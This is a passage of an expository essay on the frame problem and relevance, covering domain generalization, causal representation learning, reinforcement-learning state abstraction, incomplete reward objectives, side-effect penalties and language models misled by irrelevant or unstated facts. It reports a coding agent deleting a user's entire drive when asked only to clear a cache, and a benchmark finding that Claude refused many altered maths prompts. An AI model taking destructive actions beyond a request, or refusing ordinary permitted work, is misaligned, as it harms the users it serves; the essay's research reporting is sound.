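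Results on realistic pictures were disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization and seven other methods for handling new environments. The study used seven datasets and tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training, with a modern network and randomly cropped and recoloured pictures, matched or beat the best of the special methods. It also beat the best published results on four standard datasets by between 0.8 and 2 percentage points.

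Some earlier successes may have come from how the methods' settings were chosen. All these methods have settings such as λ, and choosing the value that works best in the test environment requires data that the method is supposed to do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason, that the penalties may make networks fit the training data worse and so perform worse everywhere. It proposes minimizing the penalty only among models that already have the lowest training error. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more environments than misleading features.

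The benchmarks may also be part of the problem. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether the popular datasets contain shifts that would make a shortcut fail. In most of them, networks that do better in the training environments also do better in the new ones, which should not happen if success in training came from a harmful shortcut. The comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz is therefore good evidence that the special methods add little on such datasets, but weaker evidence about cases like the X-rays.

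### Looking for causes

Supporters of causal representation learning, including Bernhard Schölkopf and Yoshua Bengio, have a more ambitious aim. They want networks to turn pixels into variables that correspond to separate causes, such as the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp. A planner could then predict what would happen if someone moved the cup and left the lamp alone.

Pictures alone do not determine these variables. Suppose position and brightness vary independently, each following a bell curve of the same width. Their sum and difference then also vary independently and follow bell curves, so a network can describe the pictures just as well using those instead. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem arises in general unless one makes further assumptions. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to get the right variables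 without supervision. Later work showed that, under certain assumptions, a model can recover the variables from data in which someone has intervened on each cause.

Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge tested several such methods in 2025, in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They built an optical experiment designed to meet the methods' core assumptions, and they controlled the causes, so they knew what the methods should recover. Every method failed to recover the causes, and most failed even on a simpler simulation. The theory describes what a network could learn from ideal data, but methods for learning it from real images are not yet reliable.

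Knowing the causes may not improve predictions. In 2024 Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared models that used only causal columns with models that used every column, on 16 tasks with real tables. The models that used every column were more accurate on all 16, in both familiar and new environments. This isn't evidence against using causes to plan, because none of the tasks involved predicting the effects of an intervention.

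### More varied training data

If the training data include enough birds on unusual backgrounds, the background stops being a good shortcut. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older network both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but on sketches of the same kinds of things, CLIP got 60.2% right and the older network got 25.2%.

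However, internet pictures have their own regularities. In 2024 Qizhou Wang and colleagues found that one version of CLIP recognised polar bears in about 98% of pictures with snow but 71% of those with grass. Networks trained on ImageNet alone lost less accuracy in such comparisons, though Wang and colleagues had chosen the backgrounds partly for their effect on CLIP.

Larger models had similar trouble in 2025. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, An Vo and colleagues asked the leading models of that spring to count things in altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models were right only 17% of the time on average, because they tended to give the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The models had correctly learned a lot from broader data about what usually goes together, but they used this knowledge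 as a shortcut when the picture was unusual.

### Learned abstraction and the frame problem

In 1991 Rodney Brooks complained that in AI "the abstraction is done by the researchers", which left programs with little to do except search. As an example, he said that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary photographs. Buckner argues that deep networks have changed this. By 2018, several could label chairs in a standard collection of cluttered photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy, though no one had given them a definition of a chair.

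Buckner presents this as an answer to an old puzzle. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none" of the particular kinds at once, which George Berkeley mocked as a contradictory mental picture. Buckner suggests that the general idea is instead a region in a space of features. The early layers of a network respond very differently to a chair seen from the front and the same chair seen from behind. Later layers bring their representations of the two views closer together and move both away from those of tables. He defines one representation as more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome, such as changes in position, size and angle.

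A trained network resolves part of the philosophers' worry. It avoids Dreyfus's regress of rules because it detects the features of a chair without applying a rule about which features matter.

Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus object that designers have built knowledge into these networks, for example the assumption that a chair is still a chair when it moves across the picture. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, accepts that no learner starts from nothing, but argues that a few general operations, not specific to chairs, faces or any other subject, can transform sensory input into specialised concepts. Convolution, one such operation, also helped the program AlphaGo recognise patterns on a Go board.

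Rushing and Herrmann's *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2025) replies that this position needs a more precise formulation before anyone can test it rigorously. It adds that the book contains almost no statistical learning theory and does not explain why learning algorithms work in general. That missing explanation matters here because a network that learned locations instead of stars also transformed its input into a more abstract variable. Tolerance to variation is useful only if the variation is irrelevant, and the training data may mislead the network about which variation is irrelevant.

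Buckner's definition also depends on the task. A chair's position is a nuisance variable for a program that names the chair, but essential for a robot that must seat someone in it. Buckner cites evidence that the later layers of image networks still contain information about position and size, and Kirichenko's networks retained information about the bird's shape while they classified images by the background. Deep networks can therefore often build a relevant variable without using it. In these experiments, a person had to notice that the task had changed and provide new examples before the network gave that variable more weight.

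## Agents that learn which parts of the world to track, 1995 to 2026

A program that acts can collect some of the new examples it needs. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that bring as much reward as possible over time. Reward provides a test of relevance. A distinction between two situations matters if ignoring it changes how much reward the agent should expect.

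### Splitting a state when the rewards differ

*Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) described an agent that created only as much memory as its task needed. Its successor, U-Tree, also selected which features of a scene to use. U-Tree begins by treating every situation as the same state. It stores its actions, observations and rewards in order and tries splitting that state according to, for example, whether a truck ahead is getting closer. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the later rewards on the two sides of each split. If they differ by more than chance would explain, U-Tree makes the split permanent and looks for further splits within the new states.

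Here is an invented record of ten occasions when the agent stayed in its lane behind a truck:

| | Red truck | Truck of another colour |
|---|---|---|
| Getting closer | −9, −9, −9 | −9, −9 |
| Pulling away | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The numbers are the total reward that followed. Splitting by movement puts every −9 on one side and every 1 on the other, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Splitting by colour leaves a mixture on both sides, with three −9s among the five red trucks and two among the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance. U-Tree would therefore split the state by movement and ignore colour.

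McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway. The agent could steer but not control its speed. It lost 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point whenever a faster truck behind it was honking, and gained 0.1 for clear progress. It could look at only one place at a time, so it sometimes had to remember what it had just seen in another lane. The task had more than 21,000 possible situations and more than 2,500 possible sensor readings. A program that treated every sequence of three readings as a separate state would have needed over 15 billion states. U-Tree used 143 states and drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

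Memory solves the missing-variable problem when a relevant fact is not visible now but was visible a moment ago. It can't help with a fact that no sensor recorded, such as ice on the road. U-Tree can also test combinations of features, so with suitable settings it could discover that the two staircase switches matter together. But it learns only from differences in its recorded experience. If every truck it followed was pulling away, its record would contain no evidence for distinguishing those trucks from ones getting closer.

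### Grouping states that behave alike

An algorithm that is given a full description of the environment can find the distinctions that matter without collecting experience. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that starts with a coarse grouping of states and splits the groups until the states in each group behave alike. An agent can then solve the resulting smaller decision problem in place of the original.

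In an invented example, a robot serves hot water from a kettle. Three yes-or-no variables describe its world: whether the water is hot, whether the kettle has power, and whether the tea-pot beside it is white. That makes eight states. The robot has two actions. Pouring earns 1 point if the water is hot and nothing otherwise, and the kettle then refills with cold water. Waiting earns nothing, but afterwards the water is hot if the kettle has power and cold if it doesn't. The grouping proceeds as follows:

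1. Pouring earns a point in the four hot states only, so hot and cold states go into different groups.
2. From a cold state, waiting leads to hot water only if the kettle has power. The cold group therefore splits in two.
3. From a hot state, pouring leads to one of these two cold groups, depending on the power. The hot group splits as well.
4. No action leads to different groups depending on the tea-pot's colour, so the splitting stops.

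Four groups remain, each containing one state with a white teapot and one without. Power stays in the description because it affects later rewards, even though it never changes the immediate reward.

Two states in the same final group are bisimilar. Formally, states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a,

- R(s, a) = R(t, a), and
- P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a) for every group G of bisimilar states.

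R is the immediate reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to some state in G.

Exact grouping is of little use with camera images, because hardly any two states behave exactly alike. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) instead used a measure of distance in which two states are close if they bring similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. They trained a network so that the distances between its internal representations of images matched this measure. In a highway simulation, the network learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. When the researchers put natural videos behind a simulated robot, their method performed much better than methods that train a network to reproduce the whole image, which requires the network to represent the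 video too.

The method doesn't remove everything irrelevant. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested it in a maze with five extra variables that contained only noise. The network represented the noise if its value at one moment helped to predict its value at the next, because the network is trained partly to predict how its own representation will change. According to the paper, the method's representations suit a known reward but are less suitable when the task may change. If the kettle robot's owner asks it to fetch the white tea-pot, a network that has merged the states with and without the tea-pot can't distinguish the states where the request applies.

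### Models that only have to get the value right

Many agents learn a world model, which predicts the results of an action. A model need not predict everything, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. A planning agent commonly rates an action by calculating

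expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to value states, if this calculation always gives the same result with either model.

For example, suppose a dispenser gives a robot a white mug or a blue mug with equal probability, and both are worth 5 points. A model that always predicts a white mug is wrong half the time, but it gives the correct expected value of 5. If a new task makes a white mug worth 10 points and a blue one worth nothing, the true expected value is still 5, but the model gives 10, so it is no longer equivalent to the true model. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or ways to value states never enlarges the set of equivalent models. With enough of them, only the true model remains, if it was among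 the candidates.

The principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019 that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero turns the picture of the board or screen into a list of numbers and plans by predicting how those numbers will change. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the numbers don't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the picture. MuZero still played the three board games at a superhuman level.

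Such a model is less reliable for behaviour it has not been trained to evaluate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model generalised poorly to unfamiliar policies, which limited how much planning could improve on what the program already did. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search is weighted towards moves that are likely under its current policy, and the model is more accurate for those.

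### Choosing objects for a planner

Learning can also help the logical planners that led to the frame problem. A household robot may store records of thousands of objects, but to boil potatoes it needs to consider only a few, such as the potatoes and a pot. Planners slow down badly as irrelevant objects accumulate, because many list every action for every combination of objects before they start to search.

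*Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to score each object's importance to a particular goal from 0 to 1. The planner first considers only the objects that score above a threshold and those the goal names. The program then checks the resulting plan against the full description of the problem. If the planner finds no plan, or the plan fails the check, the program lowers the threshold and tries again with more objects.

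In one example, a robot has to put block B on block D, but block A is on top of B. The scene also contains an unrelated block, C. The first attempt includes only B and D and fails because it leaves out A. The second attempt adds A and succeeds without including C, whose score is 0.03.

The network was trained on examples from fewer than 50 small problems. A program labeled the objects in each problem by removing them one at a time and putting an object back only if the planner failed without it. On test problems with hundreds or thousands of objects, planning with the network was much faster than several alternatives, including a method that predicts which individual actions matter. Without such help, one advanced planner usually solved the small problems but solved none of the large ones within the time limit.

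This avoids the mistake of Dennett's robot R2D1, which had to work through each implication before dismissing it as irrelevant. The network scores all the objects in a single pass. If a wrong score makes planning fail, the program tries again with more objects, and with all of them if necessary, so it eventually finds a plan whenever the planner could have found one using the full list. This guarantee covers only listed objects, so the program would never find a key that nobody had recorded.

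### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent can do a single task with a very partial model of the world, but the mug example suggests that it needs a more complete model to do more tasks. Several recent theorems establish results of this kind without assuming anything about how the agent works internally.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that must make good decisions after its environment changes. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, and a change, which they call a local intervention, sets one variable to a new value or shifts it, without regard to the others. They proved that if an agent decides optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine a causal model of everything that influences its utility, including which variables affect which and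 with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model whose possible error is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. As an illustration, suppose a robot can pour boiling water into a cup or leave it empty. Pouring gains 1 point if the cup is sound and loses 2 if it is cracked, so pouring is worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of the cups are cracked. A researcher tells the robot that she will swap in a cracked cup a certain fraction of the time, and raises this fraction until the robot stops pouring. If it stops at one sixth, then

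1/6 + 5/6 × p = 1/3

where p is the usual share of cracked cups. This gives p = 20%, which the researcher has learned purely from the robot's decisions. By repeating the procedure with the dishwasher set to different temperatures, she could also learn whether heat causes cracks.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables its utility depends on, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases where it does. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the conditions. It excludes rare, finely balanced environments in which a variable affects the outcome but never the best decision.

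The theorem's assumptions about the list of variables matter more for the frame problem. The list is fixed in advance and includes every common cause of the variables on it. The agent needn't observe every variable, but it must cope with interventions on each of them. The theorem therefore implies that a robot must have learned about cracks if it pours sensibly however the supply of cracked cups changes. It does not explain how a robot could learn about cracks from data that contain no information about them. Richens and Everitt mention a change in the set of variables as an example of a shift that interventions do not naturally describe. The recovered model also leaves out anything that doesn't affect utility, such as the colour of the tea-pot.

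The result also implies that if the training data aren't enough to determine what causes what, no method of training on those data alone can guarantee an agent this robust. This limit applied to the pneumonia models because their data left out treatment.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the world. The agent must achieve the goals it is given, which can be long sequences of subgoals, nearly as often as the best possible agent would. A researcher can then use either-or goals to find out what the agent's behaviour implies about the world. Suppose a robot's gripper works with probability P, and the robot's goal is either to press the left button and then have at most k successes in 100 attempts, or to press the right button and then have more than k. A capable robot presses the button that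 gives it the better chance. If it switches from right to left when k reaches about 80, P must be about 0.8.

More generally, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence and δ is the agent's shortfall compared with the best agent. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 6 percentage points for n = 101 and 0.6 points for n = 10,001. An agent that pursues longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned any, as Richens and colleagues also proved.

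The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved similar results for agents that do well on average but may fail at particular goals. Nayebi treats each either-or goal as a bet. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the wrong one in a tenth of cases succeeds 74% of the time, 7.5% below the best possible result. A small shortfall therefore means that the agent rarely picks the wrong option. But if the options succeed 51% and 49% of the time, even an agent that is always wrong falls only about 4% short, so its score is weak evidence of what it has learned. Nayebi concludes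 that, in general, an agent's tasks require it to learn only the distinctions they test.

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent can observe the complete state of its world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption and also allowed the agent to act at random. The theorem then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains this apparent paradox by pointing out that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the true probabilities to choose well between goals. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Someone therefore still has to specify the states, but in the goals instead of the agent's sensors.

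### What the reward leaves out

The reward determines what an agent learns to track and what it can ignore without losing reward. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust would treat an heirloom vase as an obstacle at most. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a legal contract, because people can specify only some of what they want in either one.

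*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first released in 2020) examined when an incomplete reward is harmful, even if it covers most of what people value. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Because resources are limited, an attribute can't grow forever unless others shrink. A robot maximises an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

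Their example is a website that recommends posts. People value four things: advertising income, meaningful interactions, variety, and the health of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The robot's objective includes only income and interactions, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, and a minimum of 0 for each attribute, the site might develop like this:

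| | Income | Interactions | Variety | Community | Robot's objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot helps, because income and interactions had been neglected, and someone who checked the site halfway would have seen only improvement. But the robot continues until it has taken everything from the attributes its objective leaves out, and people end up worse off than before it started.

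Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. This is not always a disaster. Utility falls below any level one cares to name under two conditions:

- Among the possible states that reach a given level of utility, no attribute is unlimited. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
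- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

The minimum of 0 in the table limits how far utility can fall. For example, if two attributes x and y can add up to at most 10 and utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, then utility is about −0.01 when both are 5. If the objective includes only x, utility ends at about −1 when the minimum for y is 0, but at about −148 when the minimum is −5.

The theorem describes an objective that never changes and a robot that pursues it to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed what happens if a person keeps revising the objective. At each point the person should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from a small increase divided by the resources it uses. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for income and interactions but only 0.07 for variety and community,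 so the designers' initial choice was right. Once income and interactions pass 5, variety and community have the higher sensitivity, and the objective should change. The person therefore has to keep watching all four attributes, including those that were originally too hard to measure, and the robot must not act faster than the person can respond.

### Penalties for side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave an influential description of this problem. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective that focuses on one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others. They added in a footnote that this seems intuitively related to the frame problem, citing McCarthy and Hayes, but did not develop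 the comparison.

In both problems, nobody can list everything that should stay the same. A planner that uses the law of inertia assumes, rightly or wrongly, that unmentioned things will stay as they are. This belief doesn't give it a preference for leaving them alone, so the box-moving robot may correctly predict that the vase will break and still drive through it. A side-effect penalty is an attempt to supply that preference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a robot could keep every unmentioned attribute exactly constant, any improvement in a suitable incomplete objective would be a real improvement. They also said that this is difficult to achieve when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

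Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It measures how much harder an action makes it to reach other states, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing:

penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(now, x))

Here R(y, x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from y to x quickly, smaller if it takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. Breaking a vase makes every state with an unbroken vase unreachable, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the agent can move it back.

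The result depends on which states the designer lists. A kitchen with ten positions for the robot, a cup that is whole or broken, and tea leaves that are fresh or used has 40 states, all of which the robot can reach at the start. If R is simplified to 1 for any reachable state, breaking the cup makes 20 states unreachable and gives a penalty of 0.5. Making tea gives the same penalty, because the leaves can't become fresh again. The designer can give some states more weight than others, but has to judge which ones matter. If the states include no variable for cracks, the robot gets no penalty for cracking the cup.

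The designer also has to choose the baseline. If it is the starting state, the robot may try to stop changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating a meal. If it is the state the world would be in had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot can collect the reward and then return the world to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt. They avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

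Alexander Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a list of other goals. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue those goals. Suppose the list has two goals, serving water and dusting the shelf, and a robot breaks the only cup. Its expected score for serving water falls from 0.9 to 0, while its score for dusting stays the same, so the penalty is 0.45. Increases in ability also add to the penalty, which discourages the agent from acquiring more power than its task needs.

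The goals on the list don't have to be ones that people care about. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. A single randomly generated goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still completing its task. This is encouraging because nobody had to name the things worth protecting. But the random goal was a function of the agent's observations, so the method couldn't protect anything missing from them. SafeLife is also far simpler than an office or a computer network, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work in either.

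In late 2025, a man building a photo-sorting program with Antigravity, Google's coding agent, asked it to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. The agent ran a delete command on his entire D drive, The Register and other outlets reported that December. His request hadn't mentioned the other files on the drive. According to the agent's later account, the command had mistakenly targeted the top of the drive instead of the project folder. If that account is right, neither penalty would have saved the files, because an agent calculates these penalties from the effects it predicts, and this one had predicted only that the cache would disappear.

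## Language models and unstated conditions, 2023 to 2026

People leave most of the conditions on a request unstated. The man who asked Antigravity to clear a cache, for example, expected it not to touch his other files. Agents like Antigravity run on language models, neural networks that learn to predict how a text continues, and the user's request is part of that text. To respond sensibly, a model has to give the right weight to what the request mentions and allow for conditions it does not mention.

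### How attention weighs words

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It turns each word into a list of numbers and updates that list in layer after layer. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other words into each word. For this purpose the network computes three lists of numbers from every word: a query q, a key k and a value v. When it updates word i, the weight on word j is

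weight on j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is larger when the query matches the key better, d is the number of entries in each query, and the sum covers all the words that word i can draw on. The weights add up to 1. Word i receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Take the three words "cracked blue cup", with d = 4 and invented numbers. Suppose the earlier text asked whether the cup can hold boiling water, and the network is updating "cup":

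| Word | Match with the query | Divided by √d | exp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cracked | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| cup | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

If the earlier text had included the question "Which cup matches a blue saucer?", the query would be different, and "blue" might get the weight of 0.67. Training fixes the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, but the network computes new attention weights for each text. The lasso, by contrast, gives a column the same weight in every row.

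Attention never sets a weight to exactly zero, because it computes weights with the exponential function, which is always positive. If one relevant word scores 5 and 1,000 irrelevant words score 0, the relevant word gets only 13% of the weight. If training raises its score to 10, it gets 96%. A real model computes many sets of these weights in each of dozens of layers, so a single weight does not show how much a word affects the answer.

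Unlike a table, which has a fixed list of columns, a text can mention almost anything, so a user can tell a language model that the cupboard door is shut without retraining it. But attention can only distribute weight among words that are in the text. If the request leaves out a condition, the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. It may do so without stating the condition, or it may write the condition in its answer, after which attention can weigh those words too.

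### Irrelevant facts in maths problems

The first systematic tests gave models irrelevant information. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence was about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The models of the time did far worse on the problems with the added sentence. Telling them to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did generating several answers and taking the most common one.

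In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published a similar test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, yet several models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when a problem contained a clause of this kind, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. One such pattern is to use every number in the problem, which nearly always works in the training data because school problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need.

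Training can weaken this shortcut. Minglai Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that models were still sensitive to irrelevant facts, but that training on problems with strong distractors improved their results, including on kinds of problems that were not in the training data.

Results from 2026 depend on the size of the model. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to maths problems in Bengali, and one small model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost between 14 and 20 percentage points and used about five times as much text. Facts about a person or thing related to the one in the question caused the most errors. The strongest models seem harder to disturb. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition maths problems in 13 ways and found leading models largely resilient, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts.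 However, the rewrites changed how the problems were written and did not add irrelevant facts. In another test from the same paper, models solved several unrelated problems in a row. Those with downloadable weights did worse on the later problems, perhaps because their working on the earlier ones had become irrelevant text that attention had to weigh.

Researchers do not yet know why the extra clause causes errors. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) notes that earlier studies agreed about the models' behaviour but did not establish which parts of a model were responsible, and tries to identify them.

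### Ten facts about a city

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests whether a model can identify which facts are relevant to a task. The model plays a city guide, and the prompt lists ten facts about the city, including that a car has broken down on the street, mimosa is in bloom in a park, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and trains are late. The model has to suggest a route to the library for a visitor and separate the facts that affect the route from those it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

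Thirteen models each answered five times and were scored out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine were small open models, and the best of them averaged 28.0. Oka concluded that some models were beginning to give substantial answers to a problem that many had considered theoretically intractable.

The evidence for this is thin. ChatGPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and no person checked the scores or took the test for comparison. The prompt contains no map, so nobody could verify that a route was the best. More importantly, the prompt lists every fact to be sorted. Dreyfus's machine had to find the jockey's bereavement among everything it had stored, whereas a guide given ten sentences can read them all. The test shows that the better models of early 2025 could tell that a collapsing building was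 relevant and a flower bed was not, which earlier programs could do only if someone had written rules about both.

### Keeping track of what stays the same

Language models can also run into the technical frame problem. *ProRAC* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on artificial planning problems, such as stacking blocks and loading trucks, with sequences of up to 19 actions. Its method calls the model once for each action, with the current state and a description of the actions, to get the new state of every object. This often made the models much more accurate. In one domain, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the effects of actions rose from 45.5% to 91.3%.

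The errors that remained, and those of the same models without the method, match the old problems closely:

- After an action, objects that had nothing to do with it sometimes changed, and objects that it should have changed sometimes did not.
- When the top block of a stack moved to the table, a model recorded that this block had nothing on it, but missed that the block underneath was now clear as well. This is the ramification problem.
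- Models sometimes failed to recognise that an action's preconditions held, or invented extra ones and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini did this most often. *ProRAC* relates these errors to the qualification problem.

*ProRAC* describes these errors without counting them, and all three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The first kind of error occurs because a language model that writes out the whole state after each action has to copy every unchanged fact correctly each time, whereas STRIPS left those facts in its record. In a domain whose starting state lists every connection between locations, the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in reporting the full state from 80% to 53%. A program that kept the record itself, and used the model only to identify the changes, would not need this copying.

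### Should I walk or drive?

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread quickly, and sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*.

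Four days later the software company Opper published a larger test, which Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Opper then asked every model ten times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
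| 0 | 33 |

The five models that were always right were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The wrong answers mostly gave sound reasons for walking short distances, such as saving fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first attempt, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it repeated this argument but chose walking every time.

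Opper also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better and 46 did worse. The people saw two buttons and had little reason to think for long, so 71.5% is probably a low estimate of how many could work out the answer. Still, people also respond to the distance before they think about the car.

### Supplying the fact or asking for the goal

A model might recommend walking because it has no information about where the car is, or because it does not use the information it has. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, distinguished between these explanations by adding different instructions to the question. Jo changed the distance to 100 metres and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each version 20 times.

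| Added to the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and facts about the user and her car | 6 |
| The role, and a four-step framework | 17 |
| The role, the framework and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

The facts given to the model included that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, yet it still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs. So in this case the problem was more one of relevance than of a missing variable. The framework told the model to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, and added no facts. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it wrote about getting the person there. Jo argues that once the model has written that the car must get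 there, those words influence everything it writes afterwards. This fits how attention works, but the model produced its own wording in each run, so the experiment does not prove that the wording caused the answer.

The model already had the necessary knowledge. When Jo followed the plain question by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases, though the follow-up gives a strong hint.

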